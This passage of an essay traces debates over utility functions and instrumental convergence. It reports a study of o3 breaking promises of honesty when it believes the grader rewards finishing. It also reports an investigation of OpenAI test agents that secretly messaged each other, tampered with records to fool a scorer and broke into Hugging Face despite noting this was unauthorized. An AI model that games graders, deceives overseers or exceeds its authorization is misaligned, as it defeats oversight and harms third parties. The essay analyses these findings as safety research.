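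*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, a program that seeks the coin behaves identically to one that only runs right. Moving the coin makes their behavior differ, but this test rules out only one goal. The program could be trying to reach the right-hand end or just pressing the right arrow, and both explanations predict the same behavior until an obstacle forces a detour.

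### A score for goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices depended on which goals the observer had in mind. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw the goals at random instead. They compare two ways a policy might have arisen, either by picking it at random from all possible policies or by drawing a random reward function and then finding a policy that earns nearly the most reward. They pay special attention to sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves, so a policy that does well on them has to look several steps ahead.

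One version of their score for a policy π is

G(π) = P(π, if someone drew a sparse reward and optimized for it) / P(π, if someone drew a policy at random).

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule G = p/(1 − p), where p is the posterior probability that the policy came from a reward function. A policy with p = 0.8 therefore has G = 4.

Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to either of two others at every step. With three choices in each of three rooms, it has 27 possible policies, so a random draw picks each with probability 1/27. If all the reward is in one room, chosen at random, the best policy is to go straight there and stay. Only three policies can be best, each with probability 1/3. A policy's score is its probability of being best divided by its probability of being drawn at random, so going to the green room and staying there scores (1/3) ÷ (1/27)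 = 9. Circling through the rooms forever scores 0 because it is never best. Shah's construction would supply a reward that the circling robot maximizes, but that reward is not one of the three that can be chosen.

Xu and Rivera tested their approach on 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They trained simple classifiers to tell optimized policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it reached. Policies that scored as goal-directed stayed put less and reached more states, as one would expect from Turner and colleagues' work on power. But the optimized policies were optimized for random rewards, so the result, like the proofs about random goals, may not carry over to real systems.

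They also trained copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B further on answers to mathematics problems. Some copies were trained on every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, and others on a single random token per answer, as a stand-in for sparse reward. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart. It also worked on models trained with a different set of problems, and placed models trained on ten tokens between the two groups. The training method evidently leaves a trace inside the model, but this is much weaker evidence about goals, because all the copies were learning to reproduce written answers and none was trained to bring about an outcome in the world.

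### What reinforcement learning taught one model

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, studied a more definite goal. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so observers can't tell which one the model learned by watching it during ordinary training.

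The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through training because a capable model may disbelieve a statement of it in the instructions or recognize the statement as a test.

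They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The percentages measure how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

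The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Its behavior barely changed when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, but it almost stopped breaking the promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

The researchers repeated the comparison with trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the conflict in the documents was instead between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, o3's behavior changed comparatively little. This is useful evidence because a model that had merely become better at following any preference in its documents would have changed in both cases.

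The short description "It does what it believes the grader rewards" correctly predicts what o3 will do under beliefs that the researchers chose. This prediction could have been wrong, unlike those of Shah's function, which fits any behavior. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, since a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. They also point out that the target is undefined when there is no grader. A utility function fitted to graded tasks may then predict nothing about how the model behaves unsupervised.

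The study also leaves open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. This question matters most for Omohundro's drives, because the second motive would be an instance of the goal protection he predicted. Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between the two, because in both cases the model does what it thinks the grader rewards.

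These results complicate the hope from the 2026 exchange under Shah's post that training could make an AI value honesty. A model whose graders penalize lies may instead learn to be honest only when it thinks a grader wants honesty. Højmark and colleagues say more varied training won't necessarily help, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score as well as an honest one. They expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred behavior from 33 to 86 percentage points.

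### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the text the agents wrote while deciding what to do. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

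OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 later joined the attack. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for some hours, so participation wasn't limited to a few unusual runs.

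The attack was unnecessary even by the agents' own standards. Within hours of their first messages, they had found a way to cheat that would have earned a perfect score. They didn't rely on it because they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They spent days trying to get around this check, which did not exist.

Someone who saw only the agents' actions might think they were wasting effort because their preferences were inconsistent. The agents' mistaken belief explains the wasted effort better. Ngo had warned that an observer can make any behavior look sensible by inventing a strange enough belief, but these agents wrote their belief down before they acted on it, so the observer doesn't have to invent one.

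Wijk and colleagues had an AI system look for the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
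| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the smaller differences mean little. The system also labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive of about 60 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive of about 30. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One of the attack's chief coordinators hoped to find something useful in old logs, and reasoned that it had plenty of budget left and could help others too.

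The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such thoughts very rarely stopped them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary with the same title, adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. They tried to tamper with the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer.

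Some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. One still had a very large budget but thought it had already disqualified itself. When other agents asked it to end its run early so that they could learn how the scorer worked, it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a risky experiment shortly before handing in its work. It estimated a less than 5% chance that the experiment would help and perhaps a more than 20% risk to its own task.

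A simple utility function could explain both choices. Suppose an agent's utility is its own chance of passing plus w times the total improvement in other agents' chances, where w is a small number such as 0.1. If the agent thinks it has no chance of passing, it loses nothing by ending its run, so any benefit to the others is reason enough to do so. If it thinks it has a 90% chance, ending its run lowers the first term by 0.9, so with w = 0.1 the others' chances would have to improve by a total of more than 9 to outweigh the loss.

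But this explanation comes after the fact, and it is easy to choose a value of w that fits two cases. A proper test would estimate w from some agents and use it to predict what others do. A third case suggests the prediction might fail. An agent that had promised to sacrifice its run tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent then pressed it to keep its word, and the first agent apparently gave in, citing fairness as well as the benefit to others. To predict that choice, the function would also need a term for promises, or an observer would need to know how easily the agent gives way to pressure.

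### Two readings of the attack

Many people who had long worried about AI saw the incident as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the findings match earlier predictions on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He adds that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events as too obvious if someone had posted them as fiction.

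Arepo disagrees that instrumental convergence deserves credit. He counts it among the sweeping predictions people make before they have evidence, which he says very rarely come true. He thinks writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have predicted anything about the real world. Even on the best interpretation he can find, he thinks it does much worse than a good general model of AI behavior should. He would replace it with a framework better grounded in evidence. He says he is not an expert and calls his post a work in progress.

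His complaint about vagueness has some force for self-protection. Omohundro expected systems to resist being turned off, yet several agents in the incident ended their own runs. A defender of the drives can reasonably answer that this served a goal they shared with the other agents, so they had no reason to protect themselves. But if resisting shutdown and volunteering for it both count in favor of the theory, the incident can't test it unless someone states the agents' goal beforehand.

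The prediction about resources fits the evidence better. Two thirds of the agents in the sample wanted infrastructure or credentials that they could share, though nobody had asked them to acquire any. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of groups of agents that worked together to obtain resources and internet access. Omohundro would expect this behavior from a system if more access might help it reach its target.

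The theory is about AI systems of almost any design, but the evidence covers a much narrower range. All the agents came from one company, OpenAI, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company also sells. The main model was unreleased, and OpenAI calls it its "highly-persistent internal model". A model described as highly persistent, facing a task it could not complete honestly, is a favorable case for the theory. Someone could also have predicted the search for resources from the agents' situation, without using money pumps or the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

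The attack is even weaker evidence for the claim that AI will try to take power from people. In June, a month before the attack, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this claim needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defenses of that thesis establishes one. The agents broke into a company's systems mainly to learn about a scorer. They might have gone further under other circumstances, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover that question or how training produced the behavior. The investigation therefore cannot show whether the agents worked out for themselves that access would be useful or repeated something that training had rewarded. According to OpenAI, agents had already been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

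### The part that talks and the part that acts

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) drew a different lesson from the incident. In his experience with Fable 5 and Sol 5.6, two leading models of August 2026, the part of each model that talked to him seemed to want to obey, and apologized when it had not. But it did not seem to control the part that wrote code or prose. He thought the agents' behavior at Hugging Face fitted this pattern.

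He compares the talking part to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on Berlin's reassurances about troop movements near the border, and probably believed them. He learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The Soviet government could rightly have thought him friendly, but his friendliness was not evidence of Germany's plans.

If Yudkowsky is right, a researcher can't discover a model's utility function by asking what it prefers. Suppose a model always answers that keeping a promise matters more than finishing a task, and that finishing a task matters more than saving time. These answers are consistent, but the same model might still break 87% of its promises when it works on code, as the late version of o3 did. A utility function based on its answers would then satisfy every axiom but predict its behavior poorly.

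A single utility function could still fit the whole model if the value of a promise depended on whether the model is chatting or working. But each such exception makes the function longer and less useful in a new situation, until it only records what the model has already done. Describing the talking and the acting separately may be more informative. Wentworth's committee of subagents doesn't quite fit this case, because each of its members has a veto and Yudkowsky's ambassador has none. A model whose talking part has no veto could therefore act on complete and consistent preferences that its conversation would not reveal.

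The evidence for two distinct parts is limited. Yudkowsky relies on personal observation and an analogy, and the incident fits his claim only loosely. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway, which suggests that their stated scruples had little influence. But the agent that gave up its run had first argued itself into it, so some of what the agents wrote did guide their actions. Højmark and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its final action. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%. The researchers suggest that a model relies on different habits in different situations, which would explain much of what Yudkowsky saw without a hidden part in control. Either explanation gives a reason to distrust a utility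 function checked only in conversation.

Yudkowsky limits his claim to current AIs, so it doesn't contradict his earlier prediction that sufficiently powerful systems will look coherent. It does raise the question of what would be coherent. One participant in an online discussion argued that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than of minds. Whatever carries out a long project has to act consistently until the project is finished, but the model itself might still have a mix of habits that leads to different aims in different runs. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents pursued one aim for days and divided the work among themselves, although they sometimes duplicated effort or came into conflict. A utility function might describe that group fairly well for a week in July without predicting much about what the same model would do elsewhere.

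Another participant in the discussion proposed a test of whether models value completing tasks in general. A model that did would look for more tasks, ask for them, or try to get into situations where people would give it some. The participant had seen hardly any sign of this and concluded that models mostly just try to carry out the instruction they've been given. By contrast, Omohundro's chess program, which counts its total wins, would look for more games.

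A researcher replied that experiments on o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had systematically varied the conditions, and that instruction-following alone could not explain the results. The models also seemed to have preferences about what happened after the current task. The agents that helped others to their own detriment are similar evidence, since one noted that nothing in its task told it to help. But they were helping other agents pass a test that OpenAI had already set, and a system that valued passing tests in general would also have looked for new ones.

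## What was new after 2018 and what was repeated

The designers who objected between 2008 and 2014 thought Omohundro had described the wrong kind of machine. The critics after 2018, who had no rival design to defend, thought people were drawing conclusions that the mathematics of expected utility does not support. Shah and Thornley reject different conclusions, so each has a separate column here.

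| | Designers and their allies, 2008–2014 | Shah, 2018 | Thornley, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | AGI builders such as Loosemore and Goertzel, and forum critics | An alignment researcher | A philosopher |
| What they denied | That an AGI would run on a utility function | That maximizing some utility function makes a system goal-directed | That a competent agent must act as an expected utility maximizer |
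| What they offered as proof | Experience of building AI, and the example of human minds | A utility function that fits any behavior | A check of the theorems, and a rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences |
| What AI they had in mind | Networks of weak constraints, or mixtures of rules of thumb | Any system, even a robot that only twitches | Any advanced agent that makes choices |
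| What they concluded about risk | Mostly that the feared behavior was unlikely or avoidable | That the case for danger needs a premise about what people will build | That gaps in an AI's preferences might help people keep the power to shut it down |

The conclusions about risk differ most. Loosemore called the whole class of doomsday scenarios "extremely implausible", whereas Shah expected people to build goal-directed AI. A later forum critic had stopped believing in expected utility maximizers but still planned to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. The critic argued that a system can be goal-directed without maximizing a simple utility function, as people are, and that selection may favor systems that seek power. Someone could therefore give up utility functions and still worry about AI risk. Wei Dai had already reached a similar position, which also appeared in a 2011 thread, but few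 of the designers had reached it.

### The machines in question

By 2018 some researchers wanted to build something close to what Loosemore had said no real AI would use. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function separately from the agent that would maximize it. They thought that reinforcement learning could cover essentially every economically valuable task that people do on a computer. They also saw an advantage in separating the agent's objective from its behavior, because anyone who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for. The program that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin shows how that inference from the reward function can fail.

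Loosemore's forecast was still partly right. In this plan the reward function scores the agent from outside, during training, and the agent itself is a deep neural network, which has more in common with his swarm of weak constraints than with a program that stores its goals as statements. The language models that attacked Hugging Face were also neural networks, and many of them sought credentials they could share even though nobody had written a utility function into them. So the designers were largely right about the architecture but wrong to expect that it would make the system safe. Loosemore could reply that his own design would not have been trained to maximize a score, but nobody has built that design to test whether it would be safer.

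The designers' practical attitude returned in the discussion under Shah's post. One commenter thought an hour with the source code was worth five hours of philosophy, and suggested that safety researchers write a checklist of failures for whoever designs the first AGI to look for. This advice would have suited the planning engines that AI builders described to Loosemore. It helps less with a large neural network, because the source code shows how training adjusts the network but not what the network has learned.

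### A proof that changed sides

Tyler defended utility functions by pointing out that they can describe any behavior. Shah concluded from the same fact that we have no reason to expect any particular behavior from an agent just because it maximizes a utility function.

The proof therefore moved from one side of the debate to the other, but its earlier and later uses overlapped. Dewey had included it in his 2011 draft to explain why utility maximizers have no characteristic behavior, which is closer to Shah's purpose than to Tyler's. Leike and colleagues used it in November 2018, shortly before Shah's post, to show that a suitable reward function exists.

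The version with rewards also had a precedent. In 2011 Hibbard argued on an AGI mailing list that anyone could turn Dewey's utility maximizer into a reward maximizer by giving it no reward until the last step m and then setting

final reward = Σ U(r) · P(r, given the history up to step m),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes r. Dewey replied that rewards in his framework come from the environment, so nobody can define them to equal whatever a proof requires. His reply doesn't apply to the plan of Leike and colleagues, because there the people training the agent do choose the reward function.

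Tyler's opponents had already worked out most of the case against him. They said that assigning a utility of 1 to whatever an agent has done predicts nothing. One of them explained why by comparing utility functions to the crystal spheres astronomers once used to account for the planets. A model with enough spheres can match the observations, but it takes more bits to write down than Newton's theory. The critic thought that predicting a person with a utility function would likewise take more bits than predicting them from a description of their interests and tolerances. A utility function can model any behavior equally well, so it doesn't favor the behavior people actually show. Fernandez and Orseau and colleagues later based their definitions of agency on the same concern for short descriptions.

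The defenders also had a version of the later reply. In another exchange, one of them proposed giving each utility function a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If a plain function takes 100 bits and the function that labels every action takes 1,000, the plain one starts out 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable, so an observer can mostly ignore the other if both fit the behavior. Shah accepted something similar in his exchange with Grace, when he said that the coherence argument works if an agent probably cares about simple things. But he treated this as an assumption about the agent, while the earlier defender presented it as an ordinary observation that people's actions usually have a purpose others can understand.

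A weaker objection from that exchange was that a function with only the values 0 and 1 can't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a utility function over lotteries has to take every value in between. But only the individual histories are limited to 0 and 1, and lotteries over them can have any value in between. If the approved history has utility 1 and every other history has 0, a lottery with a 30% chance of the approved history has an expected utility of 0.3.

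Tyler and his critics had mostly argued about whether utility functions are a good way to describe people, so it mattered to them whether the labels counted as a real utility function. Shah could accept the labels as a utility function because he was asking about the danger from AI.

### Whether competent agents need a utility function

Thornley is closer to the designers than Shah is, because he also holds that a competent agent can do without a utility function.

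The closest precedent for Wentworth's argument came from a participant in the dispute with Tyler's side, not from one of the AI builders. The participant said that von Neumann and Morgenstern begin by assuming that the agent can rank everything, so citing their theorem to show that people have utility functions begs the question. They also thought that people want many things that sometimes conflict, and mentioned the forum's many posts about akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best. Wentworth's committee of subagents models these conflicting wants mathematically.

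Thornley had to do more than repeat the point about ranking, because the defenders could answer that an agent without a complete ranking would lose money. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that this answer, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, needs substantive assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is probably false. The designers had rarely examined the money pumps, and instead rejected the kind of machine they thought the argument applied to.

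Thornley's objection doesn't directly support Loosemore's, because it concerns which choices an agent makes, while Loosemore's concerns how the agent makes them. A network of weak constraints could settle into a complete ranking of its options, and an old-fashioned logical program could work from the partial rankings that Eckersley recommended, leaving some comparisons open forever.

Shah resembles Loosemore more than Thornley does in suspecting opponents of hiding a conclusion in the word "intelligence". Loosemore accused Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, of trying to replace the word's ordinary meaning. He thought their definition allowed people to call a dangerous, fanatical optimizer intelligent even though the machine contradicted what it knew about its own errors. Shah objected instead to people who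 would refuse to call the harmless but knowledgeable twitching robot intelligent because it pursues nothing.

### Waste and self-correction again

The defenders changed their argument less than the critics did. Omohundro had said that an inconsistent system wastes resources and will repair itself. Soon after Shah's post appeared, a commenter suggested that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, the goal-directed part will tend to remove the rest and turn the AI into an expected utility maximizer, and wondered whether someone could prove how little goal-directedness would start this process.

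Shah thought such a theorem would need an assumption about the other parts of the AI, for example that the goal-directed part can outcompete them. He also considered defining goal-directed behavior as the kind that tends to grow and outcompete other kinds, which would make the conclusion true only by definition.

Grace's essay for AI Impacts gives this idea its fullest later treatment. She only partly shifted the source of coherence from the system to its training, since self-correction is the only source she examined in detail. The 2026 defense of the coherence argument under Shah's post made the shift completely. Omohundro had begun it in 2013 with his version about designers' incentives, but the later defender could point to a training method that companies already use.

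Grace also starts from a different kind of system. She asks in a footnote what an incoherent creature's preferences could consist of, since they can't be consistent numbers. They could be a set of pairwise comparisons, possibly circular, or a direct rule from situations to actions. In her most elaborate example, the creature has a noisy link from options to feelings and rules such as not choosing out of selfishness, with an exception to that rule when it feels more than 50% scared.

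Grace's argument, unlike Omohundro's example of a chess robot, starts from the kind of system expected by designers who thought AGI would be a "heuristic soup". She can accept that an AGI will begin as a mixture of feelings and exceptions and still ask whether it will remain one. Part of her evidence that it might not is that people notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them. Loosemore had also used people as evidence, in his case that intelligence doesn't need a utility function. Both are right about people, who resolve some conflicts and leave many others alone, so the human example can't show how far an AI would go in resolving its own.

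### Influence or independent rediscovery

There is little sign that anybody went back to the designers' objection, so "revival" may be the wrong word. Shah's post discusses Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Dewey but none of the AGI builders who had objected. The paper by Leike and colleagues cites Omohundro and Dewey but not Loosemore or Goertzel. Grace names Ngo and Drexler as others who had made arguments similar to Shah's. She also says that people had observed before Shah that any behavior fits some utility function, but she doesn't name them, and she notes at the start that she hadn't read everything on the subject.

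Missing citations on a forum are weak evidence of independent discovery, because people there often write from memory. Shah remembered seeing the construction somewhere besides the paper by Leike and colleagues, so he may have picked it up from a discussion that descended from Tyler's. But the proof is also easy to rediscover. Tyler said Dewey's version was essentially the same as one Tyler had already given. Dewey introduced his with the word "trivially", and Leike and colleagues called theirs a trivial example. Dreier had made the philosophical point in 1996, but Shah read him only after writing the post. Any influence probably came through people studying utility maximizers, not through the designers who rejected them.

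The two groups had certainly met, since Dewey presented his paper at an AGI conference in 2011. He mainly wanted to convince people there that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly. He reported afterwards that most listeners had understood this, but that almost nobody thought the problem was urgent or solvable. He hoped that hearing the idea repeatedly would eventually persuade them.

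Hibbard, an early critic, changed his emphasis well before 2018. In 2006 he had mocked the idea of a superintelligence that confuses tiny smiley faces with people, but in 2012 he proposed a design that addressed unwanted intermediate goals. In the first stage of the design, the AI builds a model of its surroundings, and he showed that an agent could do this without taking any unintended actions to help it build the model. Loosemore appears to have published nothing more on the question after 2018.

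The clearest case of rediscovery comes from outside the alignment forums. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* appeared in December 2018, within weeks of Shah's post, on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University. Its author had discovered Omohundro's paper through a Vox article, searched online for anyone with the same criticism, and found nobody. A commenter in the 2011 thread had already made much the same point about chess programs.

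The Utrecht author argues that people define the set of possibilities a program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that set. A chess program searches chess positions. More computing power lets it search more of them but can't add torturing a grandmaster to its options, whether its makers used symbolic rules, neural networks or simulated evolution. The author thinks that, strictly speaking, the goal of winning belongs to the programmers, though it can be useful to talk as if the program had it. In the author's view, the reply that a program could search a wider set of possibilities begs the question. A military drone taught to play chess might well kill its opponent, but people would already have given it the ability to identify and kill combatants.

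This objection works well against Omohundro's chess robot but is weak against his general claim. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that chess programmers can supply a complete imaginary universe, but nobody knows how to do this for an AI meant to increase the number of diamonds in the physical world. A useful general agent has to search a very wide set of possibilities, so the drone is closer than the chess program to what companies want to build. The author also assumes that people know the limits of the search. OpenAI, for example, failed to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

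Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, brought a related question into an academic journal. They distinguish being very intelligent from being a general agent, which can act in many contexts, and observe that people who worry about superintelligence commonly assume both. They argue that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, can't become a general agent, because a general agent needs desires that can direct its behavior across many contexts, and an AI without such desires can't produce them by itself. Neither Shah's construction nor Thornley's rule addresses this argument.

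A 2024 forum critique, written for a fellowship application and a course on AI safety, repeated the designers' claim almost unchanged. It says Omohundro assumed that AI systems have clearly defined utility functions, and objects that language models such as GPT-3.5 mostly work without explicit goals. Omohundro had not assumed this, as a forum participant had explained to one of his critics about ten years earlier. The critique cites neither Loosemore nor the coherence debate among its ten references.

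The critique also repeats the complaint that advanced AI is unpredictable, with newer examples. Language models had suddenly gained abilities such as three-digit addition as companies made them larger. This is evidence that a model's abilities are hard to forecast, but not much evidence about what the model will do with them. The earlier comparison with a strong chess program still applies.

Two parts of the critique go beyond the earlier exchange. It cites the mathematician Olle Häggström for the possibility that a superintelligence might discover objective moral truths and drop a harmful goal because of them. This would require both that such truths exist and that recognizing one is enough to motivate the system. The critique also concedes, as the designers never had to, that newer models such as o1 had begun to show signs of goals in controlled tests. This was early evidence that the premise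 it disputed was becoming true.
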